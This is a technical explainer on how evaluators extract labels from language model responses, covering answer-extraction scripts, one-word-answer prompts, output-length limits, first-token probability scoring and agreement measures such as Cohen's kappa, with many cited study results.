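# Turning a Language Model's Written Answer into a Label: One-Word Answers, Extraction Scripts and Human Coding

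## From a written answer to a label

A language model is a computer program that predicts how a text will continue. It works on tokens, which are words or parts of words. The university textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives the example of a text that breaks off after "So long and thanks for". The model assigns a probability to every possible next token, such as 0.44 for "all" and 0.33 for "the". Software picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again, until it picks a token that marks the end of the response. If the software draws at random from the likely tokens instead of always taking the most probable one, the same question can produce a different response each time.

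A base model, which has only learned to continue web text, makes a poor assistant. When a user told an early one to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, it returned a similar request, to explain the theory of gravity to a six-year-old. Developers therefore train the model further on many instructions paired with suitable responses. The resulting instruction-tuned model replies to the question, usually in sentences that include explanations and caveats along with the answer.

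Some of the extra text improves the answer, because models solve problems with several steps more often when they write out the steps first. Researchers first obtained this written reasoning, called chain of thought, by putting worked examples in the prompt. Developers now train models to produce it by giving them problems whose answers a program can check and rewarding correct responses. Reasoning models write a long passage of reasoning, often hidden from the user, before the visible answer. OpenAI's o1-preview, released in September 2024, was an early example.

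### Why evaluators need a label

People who test models usually want to assign each response a single category, called a label, such as "B", "yes" or "refused". MMLU, a common benchmark, has 15,908 questions in 57 areas that include medicine and law, and its accuracy score is based on how many of the model's answer letters match the correct ones. A refusal rate is likewise based on a count of the responses that a person or program has marked as refusals. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) gives models psychological tests of sexism, racism and morality, and each reply has to be matched to one of the answer options before anyone can calculate a score.

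Labels are also used to train models and to choose among their answers. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists an exact answer checker among the verifiers that supply rewards in training, next to compilers and proof checkers. It also describes self-consistency, in which a model produces several chains of reasoning for one question and the most common final answer is chosen. Both methods need to find the final answer in each response. A misread answer matters more in training than in a benchmark, because it rewards the wrong response and makes the model more likely to produce it.

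### The pipeline and the score

Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, describes the stages from prompt to score. The model generates a response to the prompt, and extraction takes the answer from that response. Normalisation then removes differences of form that do not matter, so that 18, $18 and 18.0 count as the same number, or "(c)" and "C." as the same letter. Finally, the scorer compares the result with the answer key, the list of correct answers.

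Molfese, Moroni and colleagues (2025), in *Right Answer, Wrong Score*, write accuracy on a multiple-choice test in a way that keeps the extraction step in view:

Acc(f, s) = (1/N) · Σ 1[s(tᵢ) = aᵢ]

Here f is the model, tᵢ is its response to question i, s is the extraction method (including any normalisation), aᵢ is the key's answer to question i, and N is the number of questions. The term in square brackets is 1 when the label s(tᵢ) equals aᵢ and 0 otherwise, so accuracy is the share of questions where the two match. Accuracy depends on both f and s, although results tables normally list only the model. Verma applied different extraction rules to the same set of responses from one model and got scores from 54.59% to 90.37%.

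Official guidance also treats the scoring of outputs as part of the evaluation protocol, along with the choice of questions and the format of the prompts. This guidance, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), in which nine countries and the European Union work on common testing methods. The network asks evaluators to check automated scoring against human judgement on a representative sample.

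In an invented example, a question has four options, the correct answer is C, and the model responds: "(B) is tempting, but the correct choice is (C). A common mistake is to pick A."

| Extraction method | Label | Result against key C |
|---|---|---|
| First option letter in the text | B | Wrong |
| Last option letter in the text | A | Wrong |
| Letter after the word "Answer:" | None | Extraction failure |
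| A person reading the response | C | Right |

The person has found the intended answer, the one a careful reader would say the response commits to. The first two rules have produced false extractions, which are labels that differ from the intended answer. Such errors can raise a model's score as easily as lower it. If the correct answer had been B, the first-letter rule would have given a point to a response whose intended answer was C.

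Researchers use rules much like these. *ScopeBench* (2026), a test of how models handle cultural norms, specifies a set format and on one task takes the first standalone letter from A to F. *Probing Memes in LLMs* (2026) requires a line that begins with "Answer:" and, in a first round of scoring, marks all other responses wrong. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) searches for phrases such as "Option C is correct" and, if it finds none, takes the first isolated letter in the final sentence. On the invented response, that fallback would mistake the article in "A common mistake" for the answer A.

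### Six ways to get the label

Evaluators can intervene before the response is complete or process it afterwards. The most direct approach is to instruct the model to answer in one word, which leaves hardly anything to extract. First-token scoring takes the option letter with the highest probability at the first position of the response and ignores the written text. Constrained decoding blocks, at each step of generation, every token that would break a required format. Once the response is finished, a script can search it for a regular expression, a pattern such as "answer is" followed by a letter. An extractor model, either a second language model or a classifier, can also read the response and return the label. In human coding, people assign the labels by following written rules.

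### Four outcomes, and what to do with two of them

On a test with an answer key, four outcomes are worth distinguishing. The label may match the key (right) or differ from it (wrong). The method may find no label in a response that contains an answer, which is an extraction failure. Or the response may not commit to any answer. A script returns the same blank in the last two cases, so telling them apart requires reading the response.

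Responses without a committed answer are a mixed lot. Molfese and colleagues gave their human coders a tag for them, "[No valid answer]", and asked for the reason each time. The permitted reasons were:

- conflicting answers, as when the reasoning places most Venus figurines in Europe and the response then closes with "Answer: B. Africa";
- a letter that does not belong to the option named beside it;
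- a refusal;
- an irrelevant response;
- a response that ran into the length limit.

In that last case, the evaluator may be at fault. Verma ran a model on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and varied only the maximum length of the response. Accuracy was 0.08% with a limit of eight tokens, which cut every response short, and 93.18% with a limit of 1,024 tokens.

When a response commits to no answer, the extraction script should return a missing value. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* counts a missing value for a refusal as a success when it checks its script by hand. Scored this way, the script was right on at least 98 of 100 sampled responses for every model.

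Benchmarks commonly take a cruder approach and score every blank as a wrong answer. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* does this. Larson and Leach (2026), in *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, did the same when they had models sort the text of scanned documents into 16 categories, but they also measured the effect. They concede that the rule "conflates classification accuracy with instruction-following". Of 38,377 documents, gpt-oss-20b gave unreadable replies on 9 and Mistral 7B on 2,771. Excluding the affected documents raised Mistral's accuracy by roughly three points on each of the three prompts they tried. The ranking of the prompts for each model, which was their main comparison, stayed the same. However, the rule does affect a comparison between the two models, because it lowers Mistral's accuracy by about three points and gpt-oss-20b's by practically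 nothing.

The gap can be far larger. *EHR-Bench* (2026), a Chinese benchmark for recruitment software, requires a verdict inside JSON, a structured format that programs can read, and gives no credit for the verdict if the JSON does not decode. The model MiniMax-M3 produced decodable JSON in only 298 of 872 responses, so its verdict score could not exceed 34%. A more tolerant search found exactly one verdict in each of the 872 responses, and 611 of these verdicts (70%) matched the reference. Every other system in the test produced valid JSON at least 97.8% of the time. Used as a measure of judgement about job candidates, the official score would badly underrate MiniMax-M3.

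The strict rule is still defensible. If another program has to read the output, a verdict inside broken JSON is useless, and a score that ignores this will mislead the buyer. Dropping responses that yield no label also biases the score, because a model that refused every hard question would be graded only on the easy ones. *ScopeBench* compromises by keeping unresolved responses in the denominator but not counting them as errors of any type. This lowers the error rates of any model with many unresolved responses, though it hardly matters here, since 17 of the 21 models had none. *Probing Memes in LLMs* scores every response twice. A correct answer in the wrong format fails the first round and can pass the second, while refusals and over-long responses fail both. The difference between the rounds is a fair estimate of how much of the lost score is due to format.

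Publishing the count of each outcome is better than using any one of these conventions, because readers can then compute whichever score they need, but someone still has to read the responses. In *More Accurate or More Efficient?*, Powers, Seum and Slhoub (2026) tested three small models on mathematics and recorded wrong answers, extraction failures and crashed requests separately, before counting all of them as incorrect. One model, Phi3:3.8b, scored 28.9% on university calculus and 2.5% on eighth-grade mathematics. They attribute its low scores to wrong answers because few of its responses failed to parse, though they note that the prompt format may have had an effect. A low rate of extraction failure does not rule out false extraction, however. Their script falls back on any number or concluding phrase it can find, and a number taken from the wrong place is recorded as a wrong answer.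 A higher score on calculus than on eighth-grade mathematics is a good reason to read some of the model's responses, and NAAIMES advises reading the responses from failed runs and any odd outputs.

### Measuring agreement

The invented example took the person's label as the truth. That is safe only if different people would give the same label, so studies have two or more people label the same responses and report how far they agree. The usual statistic is Cohen's kappa, named after the psychologist Jacob Cohen:

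κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

In this formula, p_o is the share of responses on which two labellers agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance if each assigned labels at their usual rate without reading the responses. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

Suppose two coders read 100 responses, each calls 10 of them refusals, and they agree on 94. By chance alone, both would say "refusal" on 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of responses and "not a refusal" on 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%, so p_e is 0.82 and kappa is 0.12/0.18, or about 0.67. Kappa is lower than the raw agreement because the coders agree much less often about which responses are refusals. The six disagreements must split three and three, so both coders called seven responses refusals, out of thirteen that at least one of them did. A coder who marked every response "not a refusal" without reading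 any would still agree with either of them 90% of the time, but kappa would be 0.

The same formula can compare an extraction method with a person. The resulting kappa is not directly comparable with the plain percentage agreement that many papers report instead. Molfese and colleagues report a kappa of 98.5 between their human coders, on a scale where 100 is perfect agreement. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* reports that its script was right on 98.5% of 200 responses checked by hand, with no correction for chance. With four equally common letters, the two measures are close, and a kappa of 0.985 corresponds to raw agreement of about 98.9%. When nine in ten responses have the same label, as in the refusal example, the same kappa requires raw agreement of 99.7%.

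## Asking for a one-word answer

Coders disagree mostly when a response is open to interpretation, and an evaluator can avoid such responses by telling the model to reply with a single word or letter. Two people will give the response "C" the same label, and so will a script that only compares it with the answer key. Short responses are also cheaper, since the cost of running a model rises with the number of tokens it produces.

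The instruction removes useful information too. One word leaves no room for a caveat, an objection that none of the options is right, or the model's interpretation of an ambiguous question, so a guess looks the same as a well-founded answer. A more serious problem is that the model has to answer without writing out any steps first. This barely affects accuracy on some tasks but cuts it by more than half on others.

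### What fits before the first token

Almost all current language models are transformers, neural networks that pass text through a fixed stack of layers. Each layer processes all the tokens in parallel but needs the output of the layer below it. The number of layers therefore limits how many steps that each depend on the one before the model can perform when computing a single token. A model with 60 layers goes through the same 60 rounds of computation before its first token whether the answer is the capital of France or the result of a long calculation.

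Suppose someone shuffles five cups a hundred times, describes every shuffle and asks a model for the final order. If the model writes down the new order after each shuffle, it has little to compute per token, because it can read the previous order from its own text. If it has to answer at once, it must combine all hundred shuffles inside its layers. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) express this difference as a bound in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*. Without intermediate tokens, the network's depth limits the number of consecutive computations, and with T intermediate tokens the limit rises to T.

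They also trained transformers on four artificial tasks. A single layer was enough for the simplest form of modular addition, which a network can do in parallel. The other tasks were the cup problem in mathematical form, repeated squaring, and computing the output of a logic circuit. On these, transformers without written steps needed very many layers or failed. With written steps, they needed only a few layers.

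Theorists make such limits precise by comparing transformers with circuits, which are networks of simple logic gates. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, survey the results. Under standard assumptions about numerical precision, a transformer that answers at once can only solve problems in a class called TC⁰. These are the problems that circuits of reasonable size can solve with a fixed number of layers of gates, however long the input. Adding intermediate tokens enlarges the class, by an amount that depends on how many there are:

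- If the number of tokens grows as a polynomial in the length of the input, a slightly idealised transformer can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time, as Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, proved.
- If it grows in proportion to the input, the transformer can at least imitate any machine that reads symbols one by one and keeps track of a fixed number of states. The cup problem is of this kind.
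- If it grows only with the logarithm of the input, Merrill and Sabharwal knew of no concrete problem that would benefit. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) later proved that such a short chain leaves the transformer inside TC⁰.

The last of these papers also covers padding, or adding filler tokens that the network processes in parallel. A transformer of fixed depth stays in TC⁰ even with a large amount of padding. In theory, then, the benefit comes from producing tokens one after another and using each in the next step, and a stock opening such as "The answer is" adds almost nothing.

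The theory gives good reason to expect losses on problems with many dependent steps, but it doesn't predict the score on a particular benchmark, and only experiments can measure the losses. The theorems describe what happens as inputs grow without limit, whereas a test question has a fixed length and may need fewer steps than the model has layers. Most specialists believe that TC⁰ is smaller than the class of problems solvable in polynomial time, but nobody has proved it. The positive results show only that suitable weights exist, and training may not find them. Kolaitis and Sengupta call the link between the formal results and trained models a central challenge for the field.

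### Short-answer prompts on school mathematics

Tang, Ou and colleagues (2025), in *Short-Path Prompting in LLMs*, measured the loss on the GSM8K mathematics problems. They first changed the numbers and stories in the problems so that models could not rely on memorised answers. They then gave the problems, with various requests for a short answer, to Qwen-2.5-72B and Llama-3.3-70B, two instruction-tuned models that write out their steps without being asked.

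| Request added to the problem | Qwen accuracy (%) | Llama accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.69 | 94.99 |
| "A simple answer will do." | 93.25 | 94.69 |
| "Please respond as concisely as you can." | 67.70 | 93.40 |
| "Answer in the briefest way you can." | 38.67 | 93.10 |
| "Answer directly, no thinking required." | 38.59 | 86.96 |
| "Just tell me the result." | 38.44 | 39.58 |
| "Please only provide the final answer." | 38.43 | 46.32 |

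Llama's score ranged from 40% to 93% across requests that meant nearly the same thing. Tang and colleagues found that Llama sometimes ignored the request and worked through the problem anyway, which probably explains some of the higher scores. A score from a short-answer prompt can therefore mix how well the model answers immediately with how often it works through the problem first. To separate the two, the researchers began the model's reply with the words "The answer is" and the opening of an answer box. Accuracy then fell steadily as problems needed more steps, and both models scored below 10% on six-step problems.

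The number of steps also mattered under the ordinary request. Both models solved around 70% of two-step problems but did far worse when a third step was needed. The number of steps made much less difference when the models were free to write. The theory predicts this pattern, but the experiment cannot show that depth is the cause.

In a multiple-choice version of the test, the researchers presented each question with its four options in all 24 possible orders. When asked for a short answer, both models chose B far more often than the other letters, and their accuracy dropped sharply when the correct answer was at A or D. Without that request, position had no visible effect. Many of the short answers were close to guesses, but a check of the extraction step would not have revealed this, because the letters were trivial to parse and the labels matched what the models had answered.

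On other benchmarks, the loss of accuracy varied with the subject. Under short-path prompting, which uses requests such as "Please only provide the final answer", Qwen's accuracy fell from 81.28% to 39.42% on MATH, a set of competition problems, and from 88.66% to 79.85% on the science and mathematics part of MMLU. Llama lost 29 points on MATH and 11 on the MMLU questions. Tang and colleagues recovered most of the loss with a standing instruction that told the model to apologise for not giving a short answer and then reason step by step. This doesn't help an evaluator who wants a short answer, because the response is again several paragraphs long.

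### Reasoning first, then a letter

A compromise is to let the model reason freely and ask for a letter afterwards. Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown (2025), in *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*, compared versions of this procedure on 25 models and 15 benchmarks. In one format, the model saw the options before reasoning. In another, it never saw the options and answered in its own words after reasoning. A third format began the same way, but the model then saw the options and picked one with a single token. The study shows how much the results depend on whether the model can see the options while it reasons. It does not measure the effect of leaving out reasoning, because every format included it.

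Large models, with more than about 50 billion parameters, scored 20 to 30 points higher when they could see the options than when they answered in their own words. Guessing explains only part of this gap, because most reasoning models still scored higher with the options after Raman and colleagues added the expected gain from guessing to the open-answer scores. They attribute the rest to models eliminating wrong options and using clues in the options. They conclude that multiple choice is a good proxy for open questions only if the model reasons before it sees the options.

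If a model scores ten points lower on a multiple-choice test when it has to answer at once, some of the lost points may have come from ruling out options when it could reason first. Ruling out options is of little use on an open question, so the lower score is not necessarily a worse measure of the ability of interest.

Asking for the letter separately also introduces errors. Raman and colleagues report how often a model gave the right answer in its own words and then picked the wrong option. The rate was 0.78% for Llama-3-8B, 9.37% for Qwen2.5-1.5B, 40% for Qwen2.5-72B and 67.5% for Qwen2.5-32B. It is unclear whether these are percentages of all questions or only of those first answered correctly. Either way, the high rates look more like a fault in the prompt or the scoring than a lack of ability, because matching a finished answer to a list should be easy and the smallest Qwen model had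 a much lower rate. Anyone who uses a second prompt this way, a method discussed later under extractor models, should compare a sample of the letters with the answers that preceded them.

### A deficit that changed sign

So far, asking for a one-word answer has mostly lowered scores. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (Kirouane and Petrocheilos, 2026), a study of Greek-language models, found one case in which it removed a distortion and another in which it made the test useless. Kirouane and Petrocheilos further trained open models from Alibaba, OpenAI and NVIDIA to reason in Greek, then compared them with the original (base) models on mathematics, commonsense and logic.

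Researchers tested 12 retrained versions of a language model on commonsense questions, and all 12 did worse than the base model, with a deficit of 3.0 points. This looked like forgetting, a common side effect in which further training damages older abilities. The models had reasoned at length before answering, so the researchers asked the same 300 questions again and requested only a letter. The deficit became a gain of 1.7 points, and the researchers withdrew the claim that retraining had caused forgetting.

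The most likely explanation is that the models failed to follow the answer format. The prompt asked them to end with a set answer line, and retraining had made them worse at this. The version of Qwen that the researchers released left out the line in 22.9% of its commonsense responses, compared with 0.5% for the base model. When the researchers counted only responses with the line, the gap between the two models shrank from 6.6 points to 4.0. A letter-only prompt mostly avoids this problem, and commonsense questions need few written steps, so the letter-only prompt was probably the fairer test here.

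The letter-only prompt failed on logic questions, which give a set of facts and rules and ask whether a statement is true, false or unknown. The base model scored 29.6% with this prompt, below the 33% expected from guessing. The Qwen base scored 42.6% on the study's full logic set when it could reason first, although the two figures may not come from the same questions. If a model does no better than chance on a test before retraining, the test cannot show whether retraining harmed it, because it detected no ability that retraining could reduce.

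The commonsense reversal is uncertain, since 1.7 points on 300 questions is only about five answers. When Kirouane and Petrocheilos retrained one model and changed only the random seed, the number that fixes the random choices in training, its average score moved by up to 7.7 points. A deficit in all 12 versions is harder to dismiss, but the 12 comparisons share the same base model, so they are not independent. The result is good evidence that the deficit depended on how the questions were asked, but weak evidence that retraining improved commonsense. The researchers advise choosing the answer format separately for each type of task, which fits both parts of their result.

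### Output limits set for short labels

Evaluators who expect one word often limit the response to a few tokens. If the model starts to explain, the software cuts the response off before the answer. Verma's experiment with Qwen3-8B shows how the score changes between the two extremes mentioned in the previous section. He used all 1,319 GSM8K test problems.

| Limit in tokens | Accuracy (%) | Responses that hit the limit (%) |
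|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.08 | 100.0 |
| 16 | 1.36 | 100.0 |
| 64 | 2.27 | 100.0 |
| 128 | 4.85 | 99.1 |
| 256 | 51.55 | 59.2 |
| 512 | 92.04 | 3.0 |
| 1,024 | 93.18 | 0.2 |

The software stopped the model while it was writing out a solution, so its score of 0.08%, or one correct answer in 1,319, does not measure how well it answers without writing one out. The larger models that Tang and colleagues told to give only the final answer still solved around 40% of similar problems. An evaluator who sees a score near zero on an easy test should therefore check the output limit before concluding that the model is weak.

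The simplest check is the share of responses that hit the limit. Verma recommends raising the limit on a trial sample until this share is close to zero and the score stops rising, and reporting both figures with the result. Scores in the middle of the table are the most misleading, because 51.55% looks like the score of a mediocre model even though more than half of the responses were incomplete.

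### Tasks that lose little

Before reasoning models became common, Sprague, Yin and colleagues collected 1,218 comparisons between direct answers and written reasoning from 110 papers for *To CoT or not to CoT?* (2024). Reasoning raised scores by an average of 14.2 points on symbolic tasks such as sorting words, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. Across all other categories, scores averaged 56.8 with reasoning and 56.1 without. Their own tests of 14 models on 20 datasets gave similar results, with little or no difference on commonsense, language understanding and reading comprehension.

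The subject of a test is only a rough guide to whether reasoning helps. On MMLU, up to 95% of the gain from reasoning came from questions where an equals sign appeared in the question or the response. Some questions also require steps that aren't obvious. The moral scenarios in MMLU ask for a judgement on two separate situations and offer the combinations as options. The study lists them among the few cases outside mathematics and logic where reasoning clearly helped.

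Later work found something similar for models that do not reason by default. In *Prompting Science Report 2: The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) asked the models each question 25 times per condition. Asking non-reasoning models to think step by step generally raised their average scores slightly. It also made their answers more variable, and they sometimes got questions wrong that they would otherwise have got right. So a one-word answer is a reasonable choice for recalling a fact or for simple classification. On an unfamiliar task, an evaluator can try both one-word answers and step-by-step reasoning on a sample of the questions and compare the scores.

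Sometimes the evaluator wants to measure a model's immediate answer. A company that will use a model to sort messages with one-word labels should test it with one-word labels, since a score obtained with reasoning would describe a slower and more expensive system. Kirouane and Petrocheilos gave their models 9,751 Greek language questions without requesting reasoning, to find out whether training on reasoning alone had damaged the models' ability to answer directly. Written reasoning could have hidden such damage. They found none in Qwen, where the base model scored 68.0% and the retrained version 68.3%.

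### When the reasoning is hidden

A reasoning model can think in a hidden passage and then show a single word. The label is as easy to read as before, and the model still has its intermediate tokens, since hiding them from the user doesn't change the computation. But most of the cost saving is lost. Telling the model to reason also becomes largely redundant. Meincke and colleagues found that asking reasoning models to think step by step brought only marginal gains, while responses took 20% to 80% longer.

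Output limits are riskier when a model reasons before answering, since the hidden reasoning usually counts towards them. Verma ran Qwen3-8B with thinking switched on and a limit of 256 tokens. The reasoning used up all the tokens, no response reached its answer section, and accuracy was 8.4%. The responses scored as correct were presumably those where the script found the right number in the unfinished reasoning. Much larger limits can also be too small. In the Greek study, the Qwen base model scored 20.8% with a limit of 1,536 tokens, because 670 of 1,000 responses never reached a final answer. With 4,096 tokens it scored 77.2%, better than its score without thinking.

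A reasoning model with its thinking switched off writes nothing before the answer, like the models that Tang and colleagues tested. A minimal setting may leave a few reasoning tokens or none. The evaluator has to check the responses for reasoning, because the switch does not always work. Kirouane and Petrocheilos set the reasoning effort of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b to "none", but all 1,000 responses contained a reasoning passage. Their script was written for responses without reasoning and read the passage and the answer as one text, which left 95 logic responses without a label. The models in the study that enclose their reasoning in dedicated markers produced no reasoning in 9,751 responses when thinking was switched off.

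The opposite mistake is harder to notice. In a later run, a default setting turned the thinking off without warning, and four processors ran for four hours producing direct answers that the researchers had filed as reasoned ones. They caught the error only because the answer line was missing from 1.1% of the responses, compared with 24% in an earlier run of the same model. The faulty run looked better than the correct one by the usual measure of extraction. Recording the number of reasoning tokens in each response would have exposed both mistakes at once.

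## Reading the probability of the answer letters

An evaluator can also get a letter without having the model write anything. A program looks up the probabilities that the model assigns to "A", "B", "C" and "D" as the next token and picks the most probable letter. This method, called first-token scoring, needs no parsing and always returns a label, even when the model would have refused or started a sentence if allowed to write.

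### How first-token scoring works

Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, used the method for the first MMLU scores:

1. The prompt contains up to five solved examples from the same subject, then the new question with its four options.
2. The prompt ends with "Answer:".
3. The model runs once, and the program reads the probabilities of the tokens A, B, C and D at the next position.
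4. The letter with the highest probability becomes the label.

"Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding" mainly tested OpenAI's GPT-3, a base model, which may continue a test question with another question instead of answering it. But after five example questions that each end in "Answer:" and a letter, the obvious continuation of a new question's "Answer:" is another letter. The largest GPT-3 scored 43.9%, compared with 25% for guessing.

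Researchers still score base models this way. *Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (2026), a study of how to train small models on the outputs of larger ones, uses probabilities on 15 multiple-choice benchmarks and generates no text. *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (2026), a test of university mathematics, gives the usual reasons for ranking options by probability: there is no answer to parse, repeated runs give the same result, and every option gets a score.

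### Probability that goes to other words

An instruction-tuned model often starts its reply with a word instead of an answer letter. Suppose that "The" has a probability of 0.90 at the first position and the four letters share 0.07, with A at 0.03, C at 0.02, and B and D at 0.01 each. First-token scoring ignores "The" and reports A, with 0.03/0.07 or 43% of the letter probability, although the model's full reply would have been "The answer is C". The 43% applies only to the 7% of replies that would have started with a letter, but it looks like moderate confidence in A.

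Even the 0.03 may not be support for option A, because "A" is also an English word. Cappelletti, Poppi and colleagues (2025) point out in *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* that a reply can begin "A possible answer could be C".

Even when the answer letters are improbable, their ranking can be informative. In one study, the most probable first token of Llama-3.1-8B was a valid letter on only 9.5% of MMLU questions, yet the highest-ranked letter was correct on 63.1%. Gemma-2-9B scored 33.9% by the same method and 72.1% when the researchers supplied the first words of its reply. An evaluator could not have learned from the labels alone that Llama's 63.1% was roughly sound and Gemma's 33.9% was badly wrong.

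### One base model, three MMLU scores

In 2023, users of a public leaderboard noticed that Meta's LLaMA models had much lower MMLU scores there than in Meta's own paper. Hugging Face, which ran the leaderboard, investigated. Its article *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* compares three programs meant to compute the same MMLU score. The first compared the probabilities of the answer letters. The second let the model generate a letter. The third compared the probabilities of whole answers, such as "C. The second pharyngeal arch".

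| Model | Letter probabilities (%) | Generated letter (%) | Whole-answer probabilities (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 63.6 | 63.7 | 48.8 |
| LLaMA-30B | 58.4 | 58.3 | 45.7 |
| Falcon-40B | 55.8 | 57.1 | 52.7 |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 26.2 | 25.6 | 33.3 |

Falcon-40B ranked first under the third program but behind both LLaMA models under the other two. The prompts also differed slightly, so the scoring rule may not explain the whole gap. The maintainers of the third program later changed it to match the original method.

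The first two columns are nearly the same. Across all eight models compared, scores from letter probabilities and from generated letters differed by at most 2.4 points. These were base models given five examples in the prompt, the conditions Hendrycks and colleagues designed the method for.

### First tokens and written answers in 2024

Two studies then tested the method on instruction-tuned models. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, told six models to give only a single letter. They recorded the most probable letter at the first position, let the model write its reply anyway, and had a trained classifier read the reply. The results on MMLU for five of the models were:

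| Model | Labels that differ (%) | First-token accuracy (%) | Written-answer accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7b | 51.4 | 34.9 | 41.0 |
| Llama2-13b | 35.3 | 40.2 | 47.6 |
| Llama2-70b | 13.2 | 53.9 | 55.6 |
| Mistral-7b v0.2 | 10.2 | 53.2 | 53.6 |
| Mixtral-8x7b | 9.0 | 65.9 | 66.3 |

Accuracy scores understate how often the two methods disagree. For Llama2-7b, they disagreed on half of the questions, but the scores differed by only six points, because many disagreements were between two wrong answers or changed a wrong answer to a right one. The disagreements would distort a study of individual answers, such as which questions a model gets wrong, far more than they change the scores.

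Refusals caused some of the disagreement. Llama2-7b refused every question in the moral scenarios part of MMLU, but first-token scoring still recorded a letter for each. On survey questions about public issues, where refusals were common, the two labels differed in 66.2% of cases.

The solved examples that help a base model can also distort the result. When the prompt showed the required format with a dummy question and "Answer: C", Llama2-70b's most probable letter was C about 85% of the time. It was C 32.1% of the time when the prompt had no example, only an instruction to start with a letter. The written answers were spread more evenly across the letters.

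The second study, *Look at the Text* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2024), moved the answers around under fixed letters to see how often the model's choice changed. It measured the variation as entropy, which is zero if the model always makes the same choice. Entropy was 0.87 with first tokens and 0.56 with written answers for Gemma-7b, and 1.04 and 0.68 for Llama2-7b. For Mistral-7b, whose replies usually began with the letter, it was 0.52 with both methods. These results suggest that using the probability of answer letters can make the choice more sensitive to option order, whereas *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* lists lower sensitivity among the advantages of ranking by probability.

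Gemma-7b had the largest accuracy gap, scoring 30.2% by first token and 50.8% by written answer. It usually opened with "Answer:", and the Llama2 models opened with a space, so the researchers tried reading Gemma-7b's third token and the Llama2 models' second token instead. This made the choices slightly more stable, but still less stable than the written answers. After a statistical correction for the models' preference for certain letters, the token-based choices of Gemma-7b and Llama2-7b still did worse than their written answers.

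All of these models are now old, and the written-answer scores also contain errors. Llama2-7b has a first-token score of 34.9% on MMLU in both studies, but its written-answer score is 41.0% in one and 43.1% in the other.

### The same gap in 2026

The problem persists in newer models. Verma scored Qwen3-14B on the same 1,000 MMLU questions using four methods. Some of the methods used the model's chat template, the markers that separate the user's turn from the model's reply.

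| Prompt | Scoring | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Chat template, no examples | Written answer | 77.2 |
| Chat template, five examples | Written answer | 75.2 |
| Plain text, five examples | Option probabilities | 75.8 |
| Chat template | Letter probabilities at the first position | 21.1 |

Always picking the same letter would score about as well as the last row. That score was low because, after the chat template, the program read the probabilities at a position where the answer letter did not reliably appear. The model's knowledge and the use of probabilities in itself were not at fault, since the weights were identical throughout and probabilities worked well after a plain prompt.

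The gap between written answers and letter probabilities read with a chat template was 12.6 points for Llama-3.1-8B and 1.6 for Mistral-7B. Verma did not isolate the reason for these differences, so there is no standard correction to subtract. He advises evaluators to inspect a few responses from each new model family before a full run.

The error can also go in the other direction. In *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026) scored eight open models by answer-letter probability and by written answer on RedSage-Bench, a set of 30,000 cybersecurity questions. The median gap between the two scores was 2.8 points, but two models had much larger gaps. Qwen3.6 scored 59.2% by probability and 85.9% by written answer, while Gemma-4 scored 86.6% by probability and 45.7% by written answer. On 100 computer security questions from MMLU, Qwen3.6 instead scored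 higher by probability, with 80% against 57%.

Gemma-4's written score is probably low because the model failed to produce readable answers. On another benchmark in the same audit, it copied the placeholder "ANSWER: X" from the prompt on 404 of 500 questions. If something similar happened on RedSage-Bench, the letter probabilities were the better measure of what the model could do.

### Measuring the missing probability

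A simple check is to add up the probabilities of the permitted options before rescaling them. In the invented example, the sum is 0.07. In *Scoring the Wrong Question*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call this sum the option mass and treat a median below 0.5 as a warning. The check requires no answer key and uses probabilities the program already has.

In their main experiment, the prompt quoted a reading question, including its instruction to answer A, B, C or D. It then asked how many out of 100 readers who had only a short note would answer correctly, and allowed the replies 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90. On Qwen3-4B, the median option mass of the five numbers was about 3 in a thousand trillion. The model was about to answer the quoted question, so its most probable token was nearly always an answer letter, but the scoring program still returned a forecast every time.

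Guo and colleagues measured how often these forecasts were higher for a case with a correct answer than for a case with a wrong one. The average for three Qwen3 models was 0.49, no better than the 0.5 expected by chance. Starting the reply with "Out of 100 such readers, about" raised the average to 0.62 and lifted the median option mass above 0.5 on all nine models tested. But the errors in the forecasts were still slightly larger than if the program had forecast 50% every time, so an answer can be poor even when the option mass is high.

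The probabilities of the answer options can still be useful when their total is low. The software library lm-polygraph estimates a model's confidence by asking the model whether its earlier answer was true and reading the probability of "True". For Qwen3 models on trivia questions, "True" and "False" together had a median probability below one in ten million, because the models were about to write an option label instead. The probability of "True" alone ranked right answers above wrong ones slightly less often than chance, but comparing it with the probability of "False" did so 86% of the time. To find out whether low probabilities are still useful, an evaluator has to let the model write its answers to a sample of questions and compare the labels from the two methods.

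### Supplying the first words of the reply

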